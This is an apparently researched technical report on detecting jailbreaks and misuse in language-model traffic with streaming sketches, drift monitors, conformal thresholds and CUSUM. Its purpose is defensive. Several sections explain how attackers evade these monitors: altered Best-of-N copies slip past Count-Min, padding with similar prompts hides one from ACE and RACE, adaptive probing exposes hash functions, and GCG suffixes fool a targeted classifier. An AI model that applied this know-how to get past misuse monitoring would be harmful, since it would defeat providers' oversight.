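A guarantee about value does not limit the error in rank. If a thousand scores fall into the same bar, the histogram cannot rank them. *SplineSketch* (Łukasiewicz, Tětek and Veselý, 2025) criticises DDSketch for this reason and because adding a constant to all the values changes its guarantee. Neither objection seems serious for a provider that fixes the scale in advance and makes the bars narrow in the tail.

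### Accurate in practice, but with weaker guarantees

The t-digest is popular because it is small and usually accurate. It groups neighbouring values into clusters, stores each cluster's average and size, and estimates quantiles by drawing straight lines between the averages. Clusters near the ends of the distribution are smaller, which improves accuracy in the tails. *Theory meets Practice at the Median* (Cormode, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) compares the t-digest with ReqSketch and presents inputs on which the t-digest's error was close to the maximum possible. Making the sketch bigger did not fix this.

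The t-digest also failed on random data when the values differed enormously in size. Cormode, Mishra and colleagues drew about a million values, some as small as 10^−302 and others as large as 10^302. Near the 80th percentile, one version of the t-digest was wrong by almost 30 percentage points, whereas simply reporting the maximum would have been wrong by 20. ReqSketch used about the same memory and stayed accurate in the tail. But the t-digest was clearly better when the values were between about 10^−10 and 10^10.

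Harm scores fall within that narrower range even after conversion to odds, so a t-digest would probably work well on ordinary traffic. But a provider could not state a limit on the t-digest's error, which matters because attackers choose their requests deliberately.

SplineSketch divides the range of values into k buckets, uses narrower ones where the distribution changes shape, and draws smooth curves between them. For n values, its worst-case rank error is n/k times a factor that grows slowly with the range of the data. Łukasiewicz and colleagues report that its actual error is typically 10 to 200 times smaller than n/k, and 2 to 20 times smaller than that of a t-digest of the same size. With 1,000 buckets and 2,000,000 scores, the actual error would typically be 10 to 200 ranks. However, the guarantee is additive, so it is no tighter at the 99.9th percentile than at the median.

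In the table, memory bounds leave out constant factors, and "smaller factors" are ones that grow much more slowly than log(εn).

| Sketch | What limits the error | Memory | Merging | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLL (mergeable version) | ε × all scores | (1/ε) (log log(1/δ))² | Any order | δ per query |
| ReqSketch | ε × scores above the level | (1/ε) log^1.5(εn) √log(1/δ) | Any order | δ per query |
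| Elastic compactors | ε × scores above the level | (1/ε) log(εn) × smaller factors | No method given | δ per query |
| Adaptive compactors, 2025 | ε × scores above the level | As ReqSketch, less for balanced merges | Any order | δ per query |
| Adaptive compactors, 2026 | ε × scores above the level | (1/ε) log(εn) × smaller factors | Any order | δ per query |
| DDSketch | α × the value | One counter per bucket | Any order, with the same buckets | None, except in combined buckets |
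| t-digest | No guaranteed limit | Number of clusters, set by the provider | Possible, with no error limit | No limit to exceed |
| SplineSketch | About n/k ranks × a factor for the data's range | k buckets | Error limit proven for similar-sized sketches | None |

The last column matters when a provider makes many queries. Querying one percentile an hour for each of 10,000 customers adds up to 240,000 queries a day. If δ is 1%, up to 2,400 answers a day could exceed the error limit. Reducing δ to one in a billion removes nearly all of these and, by ReqSketch's formula, only about doubles the memory. Gupta and colleagues caution that guarantees with a δ hold only if nobody adapts the stream to the sketch's earlier behaviour.

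### When a simpler count is enough

If the provider has a fixed alarm threshold, each server only needs to count the scores above it. The monitor adds these counts to get an exact total. This is enough for the alert budget of Bridges and colleagues, and for any test that counts scores above a level chosen in advance.

To find the exact 99.9th percentile, each server can keep a list of its 2,000 highest scores, which takes 16 kilobytes at 8 bytes a score. The monitor then combines the 50 lists and takes the 2,000th-highest score. Each server needs to keep 2,000 scores rather than 40 because a single server might have received all the highest scores.

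Even storing every score takes little space for a single classifier at the example service. Ten million scores a day take 80 megabytes, or about 29 gigabytes a year. Storing every score from a probe like Anthropic's, which scores each token, would take hundreds of times more space, but keeping only the highest score in each exchange may be enough.

Sketches become worthwhile when the provider wants to combine summaries in ways it did not plan. Suppose it keeps the top 0.1% of each customer's scores and later merges these lists to study the whole service. A customer who sent 1,000 requests contributes only one score, so if 500 of those requests were attacks, the merged list omits at least 499 of them. The provider could keep a much longer list for every customer, but it would then store nearly all the scores from small customers. A mergeable sketch with a relative-error guarantee avoids this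 problem because the guarantee holds however the provider groups the data. A histogram with fixed bins also avoids it.

The same applies to combining hours into months. A list that locates the 99.9th percentile of a year's traffic needs 365 times as many entries as one for a day. A ReqSketch for the year needs slightly less than twice the memory of one for a day, according to its formula with an ε of 1%.

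No sketch can make up for a lack of data. For a customer who sends only 1,000 requests a day, the provider would still have to fit a model to the tail or collect scores over a longer period.

### Uses in monitoring

Many companies use quantile sketches to monitor computer systems. *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests* (2019) reports that Netflix and Microsoft had adopted the t-digest for internal monitoring and that the search engine Elasticsearch includes it. Masson and colleagues say that Datadog uses DDSketch on a large scale. These systems mostly track quantities such as response times, where the slowest requests matter most, so the task is mathematically similar to tracking the highest harm scores.

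Sketches are also common in machine learning. Gupta and colleagues list XGBoost, a popular library for training models, among the programs that use quantile sketches. The tool closest to the use discussed here is whylogs, an open-source project from WhyLabs, Herman's company. It uses sketches to summarise a model's inputs and outputs, so a team can compare distributions from different days without storing every record. This can reveal a change in the data, but it does not show that the tool detects misuse.

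There appears to be no published test of a quantile sketch for detecting jailbreaks or other harmful requests to a language model. The accounts of Anthropic's and Google's classifiers described earlier do not mention sketches, though providers may use them internally. The evidence for their accuracy comes from response times, synthetic numbers and other general data. The proven rank guarantees hold for any set of scores, including harm scores, but how many attacks a provider would notice this way depends on the classifier.

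## Finding repeated or unusual prompts with sketches

A quantile sketch summarises harm scores, so it can't reveal an attack that the classifier scores as harmless. A provider can also search the prompts themselves for ones that arrive suspiciously often or resemble nothing else in the traffic. Other sketches do this by counting prompts, using only a few megabytes of memory.

### Counting repeated prompts

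*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min sketch, a table of counters with d rows and w columns, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, a formula that assigns every possible prompt to one of the row's counters. The assignment looks random, but the same prompt always gets the same counter. When a prompt arrives, the sketch adds 1 to that prompt's counter in every row. To estimate how often the prompt has arrived, it looks up the same d counters and returns the smallest.

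Different prompts sometimes share a counter, which makes the count too high. It can never be too low, because every copy of a prompt adds to all of its counters. The smallest counter is therefore the most accurate. With w = e/ε columns and d = ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, the estimate after N requests satisfies

true count ≤ estimate ≤ true count + εN.

The lower limit always holds, and the upper limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Other prompts add at most N/w = εN/e to a counter on average. The amount they add is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds e times this bound, or εN, with probability at most 1/e. The estimate is too high by more than εN only if this happens in all d rows, which has probability at most e^(−d), or δ.

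For the example service, with N = 10 million requests a day, setting ε to 0.0001 and δ to 1% gives a table with 5 rows of about 27,000 counters, which takes up half a megabyte. If users send one prompt 100,000 times, the estimate will almost certainly be between 100,000 and 101,000. But if an attacker sends a jailbreak template 50 times, the estimate can be anything from 50 to 1,050.

The actual error depends on the rest of the traffic. Suppose 9 million of the day's prompts arrive only once and another 10,000 prompts arrive 100 times each. The template's estimate will then be about 360, and about 40,000 of the prompts that arrived only once will have an estimate at least as high as the template's.

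Reducing the error takes a proportionally larger table:

| Error limit for 10 million requests | Counters per row | Counters in 5 rows | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 136,000 | 0.5 MB |
| 100 | 272,000 | 1.4 million | 5.4 MB |
| 10 | 2.7 million | 13.6 million | 54 MB |

In the last row, the sketch has more counters than the service has requests. An exact list of 10 million prompts, each with an 8-byte fingerprint and a 4-byte count, takes 120 megabytes, or about twice that with the empty space needed for fast lookup. A provider of this size that wants to find templates sent 50 times should probably keep exact counts.

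These table sizes are for the worst case. Cormode and Muthukrishnan's *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams* shows that a sketch needs less space when a few items dominate the stream. If the k-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/k^z, with z above 1, the space grows with (1/ε)^(1/z) instead of 1/ε. For an ε of one in a million and z = 1.5, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors. It is unclear whether prompts are this skewed, since many people write their own.

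Longer periods make the problem worse because the error limit grows with N. Over a 30-day month, the half-megabyte table would allow an error of 30,000. *Sublime* (Eslami, Bercea and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds counters as the stream grows, so both its error and its memory grow more slowly than the stream.

The sketch stores only counts, so a provider that wants to find popular prompts must also look up every prompt as it arrives and save the text of those with high estimates. As with quantile sketches, making this many queries requires a much smaller δ. With 21 rows instead of 5, there is a 99% chance that all of 10 million estimates stay within the error limit, and the table still takes only 2.3 megabytes.

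Count-Min can therefore find prompts that make up a noticeable share of traffic with few computing resources. Eslami and colleagues say that its one-sided error suits security tasks such as detecting denial-of-service attacks, where missing a frequent item is worse than a false alarm. But an attacker can evade Count-Min by changing one character in each copy of a prompt, as Best-of-N jailbreaking routinely does, because an ordinary hash function treats the altered copies as unrelated prompts.

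### Putting similar prompts in the same counter

Locality-sensitive hashing solves this problem by making similar items likely to share a counter. It works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the angle between two embeddings measures how different the texts are.

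One such method, signed random projection, draws a random direction and records whether an embedding points towards it or away from it. This gives one bit. Two embeddings at an angle θ get the same bit with probability

p = 1 − θ/π,

with θ in radians. Repeating this with K random directions gives K bits, which together number one of 2^K counters. Two prompts share a counter only if all their bits match, which has probability p^K. With K = 15, there are 32,768 counters, and the probability falls steeply as the angle grows:

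| Angle between two prompts | Chance that one bit matches | Chance that all 15 match |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 10° | 94% | 42% |
| 30° | 83% | 6.5% |
| 60° | 67% | 0.23% |
| 90° | 50% | 0.003% |

Luo and Shrivastava (2017) used these counters to find anomalies in *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)*. ACE keeps L separate arrays of counters, each with its own random directions, and adds every new item to one counter in each array. The score of an item q is the average of its L counters:

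Ŝ(q) = (1/L) Σⱼ Aⱼ[Hⱼ(q)],

where Hⱼ(q) is the position of q's counter in array Aⱼ. A low score means that few earlier items were similar to q. ACE also keeps a running average of all scores and flags an item if its score is far enough below that average.

Count-Min takes the smallest counter because every collision is an error. In ACE, collisions between similar items are what the provider wants to measure, so averaging makes sense. The expected score is

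E[Ŝ(q)] = Σᵢ pᵢ^K,

where pᵢ is the chance that one bit matches between q and the i-th earlier item. This is a count of earlier items in which close ones have a weight near 1 and distant ones a weight near 0.

Suppose a sketch with K = 15 and L = 50 has counted 10,000 prompts. A request for a cover letter is at an angle of 10° to 1,000 of them and at 90° to the other 9,000, so its expected score is about 424. A request at 90° to all 10,000 has an expected score of 0.3.

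The variation around these averages depends on how similar the earlier prompts are to each other. If the 1,000 prompts near the cover letter fall into counters independently, its score typically varies by about 2. If they are copies of a single template, they all fall into the same counter, and the score typically varies by about 70. Luo and Shrivastava argue that such correlations reduce the variance in most real datasets, but they acknowledge that exact duplicates increase it. AI traffic contains many near-duplicates, so a bound that holds in every case is safer. Danait, Das and Bhore (2025), in *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation*, give such a bound for a single array:

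Var(A[H(q)]) ≤ (Σᵢ pᵢ^(K/2))².

Averaging over L arrays divides the variance by L. In the example, the standard deviation is at most 99 for the cover letter and 8 for the unusual request. That is small enough to separate scores of 424 and 0.3, but not scores of 3 and 0.3. The sketch can therefore be used to separate unusual prompts from common ones, but it may not rank the unusual ones reliably. A provider would need a reliable ranking if its reviewers could read only a few hundred prompts a day.

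### RACE and expiring traffic

A later sketch, RACE (Repeated Array of Count Estimators), uses the same arrays to estimate how densely items are packed around any given point. *Sub-linear Memory Sketches for Near Neighbor Search on Streaming Data* (Coleman, Baraniuk and Shrivastava, 2020) describes it as a Count-Min sketch with a locality-sensitive hash function instead of an ordinary one. RACE can divide its counters into groups, average each group and return the median of those averages instead of a plain average, so a single chance collision with a popular template has little effect on the result.

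Servers that use the same random directions can merge their sketches by adding the counters. *A One-Pass Private Sketch for Most Machine Learning Tasks* (2020) reports that RACE estimates density with 1% error from a 4-megabyte array, even for large datasets. The relative error is probably larger for rare prompts, as in the example above.

Neither sketch removes old traffic automatically. A provider can subtract an old prompt from the counters only if it has kept the prompt's embedding or counter positions. Danait and colleagues replace each counter with a small structure that estimates how many of the counter's items are among the most recent N. This multiplies memory use by a factor that grows with the square of log N. On news headlines and two other datasets, their version was about as accurate as ordinary RACE.

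### Fast, but with many false alarms

Luo and Shrivastava compared ACE with 11 other anomaly detectors on three labelled datasets: sensor readings from a space shuttle, images of small objects, and simulated web traffic with attacks. Every method flagged items whose scores were more than one standard deviation below the average. The table compares ACE with the local outlier factor (LOF), a popular method that they considered the most consistently accurate. LOF compares the density around an item with the density around its neighbours.

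| Dataset | Records | Anomalies | ACE: flags | ACE: anomalies found | LOF: flags | LOF: anomalies found | ACE's speed relative to fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 34,987 | 879 | 6,763 | 273 | 4,356 | 381 | 14 times |
| Object images | 50,000 | 1,508 | 7,216 | 340 | 4,476 | 519 | 44 times |
| Web traffic | 596,853 | 1,055 | 22,160 | 406 | 13,260 | 523 | 61 times |

ACE needed less than 4 megabytes for each dataset, while most of the other methods had to keep all the data in memory. It scored the web traffic in 23 seconds, or about 26,000 records a second. The comparison slightly favours ACE because it ran in C++ while most of the other methods ran in Java, but that alone would not explain a 61-fold difference. For prompts, computing the embeddings would probably take much longer than counting them. A large service would also need bigger counters, because ACE's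 16-bit counters overflow at 65,536 and a popular template could be used more times than that in a day. With 32-bit counters, the sketch takes about 6.6 megabytes.

Detection was much less impressive. On the web traffic, ACE found 38% of the anomalies with a false positive rate of 3.7% and a precision of 1.8%. On the shuttle data, it flagged 19% of all records to find 31% of the anomalies. Luo and Shrivastava say the extra false positives are not a major concern, because a more sophisticated method can filter them as long as there are few. At the example service, a false positive rate of 3.7% would mean about 370,000 false positives a day, a lot of work even for an automated second stage.

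A lower threshold would produce fewer flags, but the experiments do not show how many anomalies ACE would then find. None of the three datasets contains text.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A low count helps find misuse only if harmful prompts are more unusual than others. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) offers partial evidence that they are, from a test that added random noise to the embeddings of prompts given to Vicuna, a small open model. Jailbreaks made with GCG, which searches for an effective adversarial suffix, were more sensitive to the noise than ordinary prompts. But the results are averages over 100 prompts, and sensitivity to noise is not the same as distance from other prompts.

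*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become reliably separable in the early layers of a model. The researchers trained their classifier on labelled examples of both, so the result is evidence that the two groups differ, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks are outliers. A thousand similar jailbreaks could form a dense cluster, which a search for low counts would miss even if a trained classifier recognised it easily. The tests also left out jailbreaks made by automated optimisation methods such as GCG.

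Other work suggests that many jailbreaks lie close to ordinary prompts. *TERM* (2026) plotted the internal representations of several jailbreak families in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. The families occupied different regions and overlapped with harmless inputs. The researchers describe the plots as qualitative, since reducing many dimensions to a plot can create or hide an overlap.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) may explain why a single embedding is not enough. A jailbreak's representation starts near those of openly malicious prompts and moves towards those of harmless ones as the model processes it, so a sketch built on the later representations would probably give many jailbreaks a normal count. The paper's detector follows the whole path. It caught 95% of jailbreaks with a 5% false positive rate, and 85% when attackers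 adapted to it. These are good results for a benchmark of ten attacks, but that false positive rate would produce 500,000 false alarms a day at the example service.

The perplexity filter that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an average recall of 17% and a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a rough idea of how well unusualness identifies harmful requests. At the example service, the filter would flag 17 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, or one harmful request in about 5,900 flags. For the classifier in the base-rate example, the figure was one in 112.

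Many of those 100,000 would come from people who write in languages with few speakers or about specialist subjects. If human reviewers read conversations because they were unusual, they would read these people's conversations more often than everyone else's.

Popular jailbreaks, by contrast, can look ordinary because so many copies are sent. Suppose the provider flags every prompt with a score below 20. When a new template spreads online, the first 20 or so exact copies may trigger the alarm, but later copies will score too high to be flagged. Count-Min would detect the template only once it had become very common.

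Unusualness is more useful when combined with a harm score. Suppose the provider applies the perplexity filter to the 10,090 requests that the classifier flagged in the base-rate example, and the two detectors make independent errors. The filter would pick out about 15 of the 90 harmful requests and 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, raising precision from 0.9% to 13%. Discarding the rest would lose 75 harmful requests, so it makes more sense to use the filter to decide which requests to review first. The provider could also look for high harm scores among prompts whose counts have suddenly risen.

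### Attackers who watch the answers

The probabilistic guarantees of Count-Min and RACE, like those of quantile sketches, hold only if the prompts do not depend on the sketch's random choices. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, explain how feedback can break this assumption. If a provider blocks or slows down users because of a sketch's estimate, each block reveals a little about the hash functions, which an attacker can use to choose the next prompts. Well-meaning users can also create this dependence by rephrasing prompts the service refused.

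Random sampling illustrates the danger. Suppose an attacker can choose any number between 0 and 1 and can see whether the provider samples it. He first sends 0.5. If the provider samples it, he next sends the midpoint of the upper half of the range, and if not, the midpoint of the lower half. He keeps halving the range this way, and the provider's sample ends up containing only the lowest numbers in the stream. The example shows that a reliable method can fail completely, though an attacker cannot control harm scores this precisely and a provider would not normally reveal which requests it samples.

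Similar attacks work against sketches. Woodruff and Zhou present an attack on a classical sketch that estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items. With a probability of at least 90%, the attack makes the estimate less than half the true value. It needs a number of updates proportional to the size of the sketch, so making the sketch larger only delays it. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for CountSketch, a relative of Count-Min whose estimates can be too high or too low. The standard version fails after a number of queries roughly equal to its size, while the paper's modified version withstands roughly the square of that number. Ignoring constant factors, a modified sketch of size 1,000 could answer on the order of a million queries instead of a thousand.

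General methods can make almost any sketch robust, but they need more memory. One of them, sketch switching, keeps many copies with different random choices and uses one at a time. It repeats the same answer until that answer is too inaccurate, then takes a new answer from the current copy and moves on to an unused one. The attacker therefore learns about a copy's random choices only as the method stops using that copy. The number of copies needed depends on how often the true answer can change significantly. For a total that grows from 1 to 10 million, with a permitted error of 10%, the theorem requires about 1,300 copies.

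Another method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. The method runs several copies of the sketch and publishes a noisy median of their answers, which hides each copy's random choices. The number of copies grows with the square root of the number of changes, which here is about 36, multiplied by logarithmic factors. For some tasks, including one version of finding frequent items, Woodruff and Zhou describe newer methods that need almost no extra memory.

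Those savings apply when the stream only adds items. A provider might also subtract items, for example to remove old traffic. For many common statistics, any sketch whose counters simply add and subtract updates, as Count-Min and RACE do, then needs far more memory to resist an adaptive attacker. Starting a new sketch each day with new hash functions avoids subtraction and makes what the attacker has learned useless the next day.

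An attacker who knows the hash functions can inflate Count-Min's estimates for harmless prompts and cause false alarms, but he cannot push an estimate below the true count as long as the sketch only adds to its counters. If he sends a template a million times, its estimate will be at least a million, so he cannot hide it.

ACE and RACE lack this protection because an attacker trying to evade them wants a high count. Sending a few hundred harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one will make the harmful one look normal, which is the same weakness Axelsson saw in anomaly detection. The attacker doesn't need to know the random directions, so the robust versions don't prevent this.

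## Detecting new jailbreaks as traffic changes

A classifier learns from jailbreaks its provider already knows about, but people keep inventing new ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector becomes less effective. They trained a detector on the first month of a set of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%.

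### Ten months of dated prompts

The dataset has 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks, dated February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real prompts from WildChat, the collection Anthropic used to set its thresholds. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, Piet and colleagues had Mistral, a small open model, answer every prompt, then ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation tool. They read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed on Mistral would have stayed among the harmless prompts.

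Most of the jailbreaks in the set are simulated. About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The site recorded votes but not how often templates were used, so the researchers estimated use from 188 archived copies. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices who use well-known templates. The rest favoured templates whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then paired each template with its own harmful request.

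The other 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection of forum posts. Piet and colleagues relabelled these by hand because many posts marked as jailbreaks were role-play stories that worked for only one purpose.

The simulated jailbreaks use 76 templates, each repeated about 40 times on average, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The dataset leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request, which may change at a different pace. The researchers also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector.

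### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues retrain their detector every week on prompts it has labelled itself, because labelling all the new prompts by hand would cost too much. They first train the detector on one month of human labels, then use it to label the next week's prompts. They add those prompts to the training set as if every label were correct and train a new detector for the week after.

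| Training | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter threshold, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, and training on human labels did no better than training on the detector's own. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new ones were similar enough to older ones for the current detector to label them correctly, and training on them prepared the next detector for variants that differed a little more.

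The benefit of self-training is easily lost. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained (98.0%). At a 0.3% false positive rate, weekly retraining still helped, but retraining every two months gave no gain. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, also brought recall below that of the detector that was never retrained.

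A bigger uncertainty is the base rate. About one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak, so at 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, over 99% of the detector's jailbreak labels are correct. At the example service's much lower base rate, about 99% of them would be wrong. The experiments do not show what happens to a detector that trains on such labels every week. A provider would probably need a second stage or human reviewers to check the positive labels before the detector trains on them.

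### Judging a prompt by its effect

Self-labelling fails if a new jailbreak looks nothing like the old ones, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which ignores how a prompt is worded and tests what it does to a model:

1. Check the model's reply with a moderation tool, and continue only if the reply is harmful.
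2. Have a language model separate the prompt into a reusable template and the specific request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the template and send the results to a small model.
4. Count the kinds of harm in the ten replies, and flag the prompt if there are at least five.

The count separates general jailbreaks from other prompts that happened to get a harmful reply. If the prompt was a long story written for one purpose, the model tends to ignore the substituted request and produce the same kind of harm all ten times. If the template doesn't jailbreak the model, the model refuses most of the requests.

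At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, since a failed jailbreak usually stops at the first step. The weekly retrained detector did better on both measures. But active monitoring did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Among attacks that produced harm, it caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

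Active monitoring is therefore most useful for finding the first examples of a new method, which analysts can add to the detector's training set. A 1% false positive rate would still produce 100,000 false alarms a day at the example service. Some would come from plainly harmful requests that the small model answers without a jailbreak, and others from harmless prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse". Analysts could reduce their workload by reviewing each extracted template once instead of every prompt that uses it.

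### Watching the scores for a change

A provider may also want a warning that traffic has changed before it has any new labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

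where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 70% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only 50% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that it rarely reached in harmless traffic.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five kinds of change and repeated runs made 800 tests. The monitor passed 694 (87%). With a window of 100 scores, it took an average of about 40 prompts after the change to raise an alarm. It also raised an alarm in the other 106 tests, but either too early or in a matching stream that never changed.

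In these changes, the harmful share of the stream jumped from none to nearly all, whereas a new jailbreak might add a few requests to every million. In a separate simulation with a lower harmful share, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once about 20% of prompts were harmful.

The other difficulty is false alarms, which the monitor raised in 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. The example service receives the equivalent of 20,000 such streams a day, which would produce between 400 and 1,900 false alarms. A provider could use longer windows and stricter levels to reduce them, but it would also have to calibrate the monitor on traffic similar to its own. When Leong ran a monitor calibrated on one dataset on a harmless mixture that included chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on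 the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

### Comparing two classifiers

An attack that fools the classifier also gets past a monitor of that classifier's scores. Leong used GCG to find suffixes that made harmful prompts look safe to DeBERTa, a small text model trained to detect harmful prompts. When a group of these prompts entered the stream, the monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts.

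A second classifier that the attacker did not target may still give an attacked prompt a high score, so a large disagreement between it and the targeted classifier is a warning sign. In a larger test, 49 attacked prompts got past DeBERTa. Disagreement with the best single alternative exposed 46 of them. Adding a second alternative raised that to 48, and adding a third exposed no more.

The alarm level for each pair was the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean prompts, so about 5% of harmless prompts would also trigger it. At the example service, that is 500,000 false alarms a day, and using two extra classifiers could nearly double that number. Leong did not measure how many of the 49 would remain at a 0.1% false positive rate.

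The result also depends on the attacker targeting only one classifier. In a related test, Leong optimised attacks against two versions of DeBERTa together. Both versions had initially classified 13 of the prompts as harmful, and the attacks got 6 of those past both.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

After an alarm, the provider has to decide whether its thresholds are still valid. Conformal methods set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate and require no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The standard version works as follows:

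1. Collect n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Give each a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label.
2. Choose an error rate ε and take as the threshold the nonconformity score ranked (1 − ε)(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up.
3. For a new prompt, keep each label ("harmful" or "harmless") whose nonconformity score would be at or below the threshold.

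If exactly one label remains, the system acts on it. If both or neither remain, it abstains and can pass the prompt to a reviewer. With 300 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 271st lowest score. A new prompt's correct label then stays in the set at least 90% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for Anthropic's fixed thresholds on WildChat.

The guarantee requires the examples and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are as a group. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but a prompt from a new kind of attack does not.

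The guarantee is an average over all traffic, so even if the traffic doesn't shift, the method could get every rare harmful request wrong and still reach 90%.

In Leong's tests, DeBERTa's set contained the correct label for 91% of prompts before the shift, but for only 39.5% of paraphrased harmful prompts. For Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, the figure fell from 89% to 17.5%.

A weighted version of the method tries to correct for this. It gives each calibration example the weight

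w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so a kind of prompt that has become three times as common counts three times as much. The guarantee then returns if the weights are accurate and only the mix of prompts has changed, with each prompt keeping the same correct label.

Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings. For DeBERTa, this raised the share of correct labels retained on paraphrased prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%. It had almost no effect on the other three classifiers. The simple model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the lowest permitted weight, and equal weights barely change the threshold. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers largely fixed the problem for Llama Guard on public jailbreaks, raising the share from 55.5% to 88.5%.

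These recoveries carry no guarantee. The weights are estimates, and Leong limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The bigger problem is that the calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so reweighting the examples cannot show how a classifier will score the new prompts.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor discards any score that has left its window. CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running sum of evidence and raises an alarm when the sum gets high enough:

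Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0 and ℓᵢ = log [g(xᵢ) / f(xᵢ)].

Here f(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th observation in normal traffic and g(xᵢ) its probability during an attack. The sum rises with each observation that is more likely during an attack and falls with each one that is more likely in normal traffic, but it never drops below zero. A long quiet period therefore cannot delay a later alarm by making the sum very negative.

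Suppose the example service counts how many requests an hour score above some high level. Normally there are 10 on average, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 15. If requests arrive independently, a count of x contributes ℓ = 0.405x − 5. In the run below, an attack begins in hour 5 and the alarm level is 5:

| Hour | Requests above the level | ℓ | Running sum G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
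| 2 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 13 | +0.27 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 17 | +1.89 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 15 | +1.08 | 4.73 |
| 9 | 18 | +2.30 | 7.03, alarm |

No single count here is remarkable. Normal traffic produces 18 or more in about one hour in 70, so an alarm set at 18 would give a false alert about every three days. Five high counts in a row are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

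With an alarm level of h, false alarms are at least e^h hours apart on average, which is about six days for h = 5. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, as the required time between false alarms grows, CUSUM comes as close as any method to the shortest possible delay. Lorden's measure of delay assumes the worst moment for the change and the least helpful observations before it. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) notes that this measure may seem too pessimistic, but the strongest optimality results exist only for it. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, not only in the limit.

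The average delay is roughly h/D, where D is now the average of ℓ during the attack and measures how much attack traffic differs from normal traffic. In the example, D is 1.08 an hour. Because h grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, a provider that wants one false alarm a year instead of one a month detects an attack two or three hours later.

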